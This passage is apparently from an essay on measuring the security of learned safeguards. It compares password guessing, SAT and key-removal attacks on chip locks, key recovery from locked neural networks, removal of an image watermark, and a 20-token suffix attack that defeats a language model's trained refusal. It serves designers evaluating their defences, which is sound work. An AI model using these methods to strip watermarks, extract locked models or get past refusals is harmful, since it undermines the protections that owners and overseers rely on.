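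The proof also requires the attacker to send every query before receiving the picture whose mark they want to remove. An attacker who could query the detector about that picture might change it a little at a time until the detector no longer found the mark, without learning any secret. Lee and Chang focus on batches of queries because an attacker can spread them over many accounts, while queries that depend on earlier answers must be sent one after another and are easier to slow down with per-account limits.

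## How to measure the security that remains

Few learned safeguards come with a security proof like those for signatures, so designers must estimate their security by attacking them. Researchers who study passwords and chip locks learned to do this after key counts misled them, and their methods also suit neural networks.

### Counting guesses instead of passwords

According to a NIST table that Bonneau reproduced in a talk on password statistics, a password of eight characters chosen at random from a set of 94 has 52.7 bits of entropy. For eight-character passwords that people make up, the table gives only 18 to 30 bits, depending on the password rules. These figures came from a formula, not from attacks.

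In *Measuring Password Strength*, Dell'Amico, Michiardi and Roudier (2009) worked out how many guesses an attacker would need to find the passwords of 9,317 users of an Italian messaging service, which they had in unencrypted form. Their simulated attacker learned from other people's passwords which characters tend to follow one another, then tried the most likely strings first. Finding 20% of the passwords took about 100,000 guesses (2^17), 40% took about 1.1 billion (2^30), and 90% took about 3 × 10^17 (2^58).

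An attacker who began with usernames, common passwords and other users' passwords did much better at the start, finding 29% of the passwords in 10,431 guesses. A curve showing what share of the passwords an attacker can find with a given number of guesses can describe all these results, while a single number of bits cannot.

Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, in *Guess again (and again and again)*, found that the stronger of two password policies can depend on how many guesses an attacker makes. One policy required only that passwords have at least 16 characters. The other required at least eight, including upper- and lower-case letters, a digit and a symbol, and banned dictionary words. NIST's formula gave both policies 30 bits of entropy. After a billion guesses, a simulated attack had found 9.5% of the long passwords and 1.4% of the complex ones. By the end of the search, it had found 14.6%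 of the long passwords and 26.4% of the complex ones.

The results also depended on what the attacker knew. For the three policies that best resisted guessing, Kelley and colleagues nearly doubled the number of passwords found by giving the attack a large cracking dictionary and some passwords made under the same rules.

### The attack that changed chip locking

A chip lock adds gates to a circuit so that the circuit works properly only with the right key. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version in which each added gate leaves a signal alone if its key bit is right and inverts it if the bit is wrong. HPNN applies the same idea to neurons.

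Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, attacked these locks with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker runs that input on a working chip and adds the chip's output to the conditions, which rules out at least one of the two keys and often many others. When no such input is left, the remaining keys behave identically, so the attacker can use any of them. The attack opened 418 of 441 locked circuits (95%), and all six locking schemes they examined were vulnerable.

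The attack works because each answer can eliminate a large share of the keys. It doesn't use gradients, so a smooth loss landscape can't explain its success. Suppose a lock has a 128-bit key and each wrong key gives a wrong output on 10% of inputs. After q random inputs, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit all the answers is at most 2^128 × 0.9^q, which falls below one at about 840 inputs. The attacker still has to compute the remaining key, which the SAT solver often made practical.

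Designers responded with locks such as Anti-SAT, which was meant to make the attacker's effort grow exponentially with the number of key gates, according to *Security analysis of Anti-SAT* by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues. A lock can achieve this if each wrong key fails on very few inputs, so that each answer the attacker gets eliminates very few keys. But if a wrong key fails on only one input in 2^64, a thief can use almost any key and never notice a mistake. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) cites a theoretical analysis of this conflict between resisting the SAT attack and making wrong keys cause frequent errors.

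Some designers tried to get both properties by combining an older lock with a SAT-resistant one. Shen, Rezaei and Zhou's *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* describes how to separate the two locks' key bits and then attack each lock in turn.

These attacks all looked for one key that would work on every input. In 2024, another group of researchers let the attacker use several keys, each correct for only some of the inputs, and cut the running time by up to 99.6%. The attacker can search for these keys in parallel on many processors. A designer who had counted only fully correct keys would have overestimated the work needed.

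### Trying wrong keys

The designer of a learned lock can start by trying random wrong keys and reporting how well the model works with each one. This test reveals locks that open for almost any key, like the 196-bit lock on the ResNet. The best result among the wrong keys matters as well as the average, because a thief needs only one key that works.

Li and colleagues exposed that failure by trying 16 random keys on each network, but 16 trials are too few to show that a lock is strong. If all 16 keys fail, the share of keys that work could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence, so the test establishes less than three bits of security. In general, n failures with no successes rule out any share above about 3/n. A designer would need about three million failures to establish 20 bits this way, and establishing 128 bits would be impossible in practice.

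The designer also learns little from random keys about accuracy close to the right key. More than 99% of random 128-bit keys match the right one in 47 to 81 places, so this test will almost never include a key with 100 correct bits. The designer can fill the gap by flipping one bit of the right key, then two, four, eight and so on, choosing the bits at random each time, and plotting accuracy against the number of wrong bits. If accuracy declines gradually, an attacker could use it to guide a search.

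LeNet, the small image classifier, shows such a decline with a 128-bit key. Its accuracy was 99.0% with the correct key, 88.6% with 86% of the bits correct, and 16.4% with random keys. With a 64-bit key, its accuracy was 98.9% when two bits were wrong. These partly correct keys came from a gradient search, which probably corrected the most important bits first, so keys with the same number of randomly placed errors might give lower accuracy.

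For a signature check, the plot drops at the first wrong bit and then stays flat. A lock based on parities would also produce a flat plot, but linear algebra can open that lock, so a flat plot does not prove security.

### Searching for the key

A designer also needs to find out whether an attacker can test part of the key separately from the rest. Sisejkovic and colleagues review an attack called SURF, which groups a chip lock's key bits by the outputs they affect and then systematically changes the key to improve it. In published tests, its accuracy was between 91% and 99%. To look for this weakness in a neural network, the designer can set one group of key bits correctly, randomise the others, and check whether anything the attacker can observe shows that the group is right. The network's accuracy alone is too crude a measure for this check, because the layer-by-layer attack on the ResNet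 relied on exact outputs.

The designer should then run several kinds of complete search. One should relax the key and follow gradients, and another should use only scores, in case the gradients are misleading. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a score-based attack called GenUnlock, which uses a genetic algorithm to improve keys for chip locks. It always found a key that met its users' accuracy target, on locks with up to 1,618 key bits. At least one search should be adaptive, built by someone who knows how the lock works and can combine methods. The attack that recovered the ResNet's whole key was of this kind.

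A search that fails from one starting point may succeed from another, so the number of restarts matters too. If each run takes c operations and succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who restarts until one succeeds needs c/p operations on average. A search that works only 5% of the time takes 20 times as much computation as a single run, which adds about four bits of security. Sixty restarts would give a 95% chance of success. If the search works on some keys and never on others, restarts won't help with the others, so the designer should repeat the test on many locks with different keys.

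### Succeeding without the key

GNNUnlock, another attack in Sisejkovic and colleagues' survey, uses a neural network to recognise the gates that belong to a chip's lock and then removes them, without looking for the key. In tests on Anti-SAT and two other SAT-resistant designs, with keys of 8 to 128 bits, it removed the lock every time. Such locks often need distinctive circuitry to resist the SAT attack, which makes them easier to find. The designers had improved the locks' resistance to one attack but left them open to another that a longer key wouldn't stop.

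The equivalent test for a locked neural network is to retrain it with a wrong key, replace the locked part, or train a copy on its outputs. The designer should repeat this with different amounts of data and compare each result with that of a new network trained on the same data, to see how much the stolen weights helped. For a watermark, the test is to change the marked text or picture until the detector misses it and measure how much quality is lost.

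### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack puts an upper limit on a safeguard's security, and later research can only reduce that limit. We can't infer a minimum level of security from a failed attack, because a different attack may succeed.

The image watermark based on pseudorandom codes is an example. *An undetectable watermark for generative image models* (2024) reported that existing attacks could not remove the mark without significantly degrading the picture, and that an image classifier trained to detect the mark failed. At the setting used in most of the designers' own tests, Wang and colleagues later removed the mark without such degradation and also detected it. They used attacks based on the structure of the code and had the public key, which the classifier did not use. The earlier results were valid for the general-purpose methods tested, but did not cover attacks designed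 for this code.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence of security when there were few attempts. The reported test results for LLA, the lock for large language models, are the best of three runs. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

A failed attack is more informative if the same attack succeeds on a weaker version of the safeguard, because that shows the attack works properly. The designer can shorten the key until the attack succeeds, then lengthen it again and record how the number of queries grows. But extrapolating to longer keys is risky. Li and colleagues needed 17,296 queries for a 64-bit key on the ResNet and 28,096 for a 128-bit key. A straight line through those points predicts about 40,000 queries for 196 bits, but the attack took 122,744. If someone found a better attack, the prediction could easily be too high instead.

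### Comparing the costs

The table compares the nominal size of four search spaces with the cost of a known attack.

| Safeguard | Nominal size | Attack cost | What the cost counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip lock on a small network | 2^128 keys | 444 (about 2^9) | Queries to a working copy | Whole key recovered |
| Sign-flip lock on a ResNet | 2^196 keys | 122,744 (about 2^17) | Queries to a working copy | Whole key recovered |
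| Trained refusal, attacked with a 20-token suffix | 2^299 suffixes | 256,000 (about 2^18) | Model evaluations | Often a working suffix, but not always |
| Code-based image watermark, strongest setting tested | 2^86 possible secret checks | About 2^45 | Computer operations, by calculation | Enough of the key to detect the mark |

In every row, the attack takes far less work than an exhaustive search. For the watermark, the work required, in bits, was a little over half the nominal figure in all five settings that Wang and colleagues analysed, as expected from a meet-in-the-middle attack, which splits the search in two.

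The figures in the table can't be used to rank the four safeguards, because they are in different units. A query needs access to a working copy, whose owner may charge for queries, limit them or notice them. A model evaluation runs unobserved on the attacker's own hardware, but takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose the suffix attack targets a model with 7 billion weights and processes 100 tokens per evaluation. Each token takes about 14 billion additions and multiplications, so 256,000 evaluations take about 2^58 operations. That is thousands of times more than the 2^45 operations for the watermark, even though the suffix attack's figure in the table is smaller.

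Even that comparison is rough, because computers do some operations much faster than others. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion additions and multiplications a second would finish the suffix search in about an hour. The watermark attack would take about 11 hours at a billion operations a second. By Wang and colleagues' formula, each of the two lists it compares has about 450 billion entries, which would fill nearly five terabytes of memory.

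Queries and running time can also rank two attacks differently. On the ResNet with a 196-bit key, the gradient search used 10,000 queries and ran for 30 minutes without finding the key. The full attack used 12 times as many queries but finished in 21 minutes. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, a few known messages and their encrypted forms are usually enough to determine the key in principle, but exhaustive search still takes about 2^127 trial decryptions. Counting only queries would make the cipher look weaker than the lock on the small network.

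A designer should therefore report queries, evaluations, running time and memory separately, along with the attacker's access and success rate. Dell'Amico and colleagues separate the number of password guesses from the computation each guess requires, which the defender can often increase. If checking a password takes one second, 1.1 billion guesses take one machine about 35 years. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make the attack on the ResNet's lock take about four months. The attack on the small network would still finish on the first day, and the limit wouldn't slow a suffix search on a model the attacker had already downloaded.
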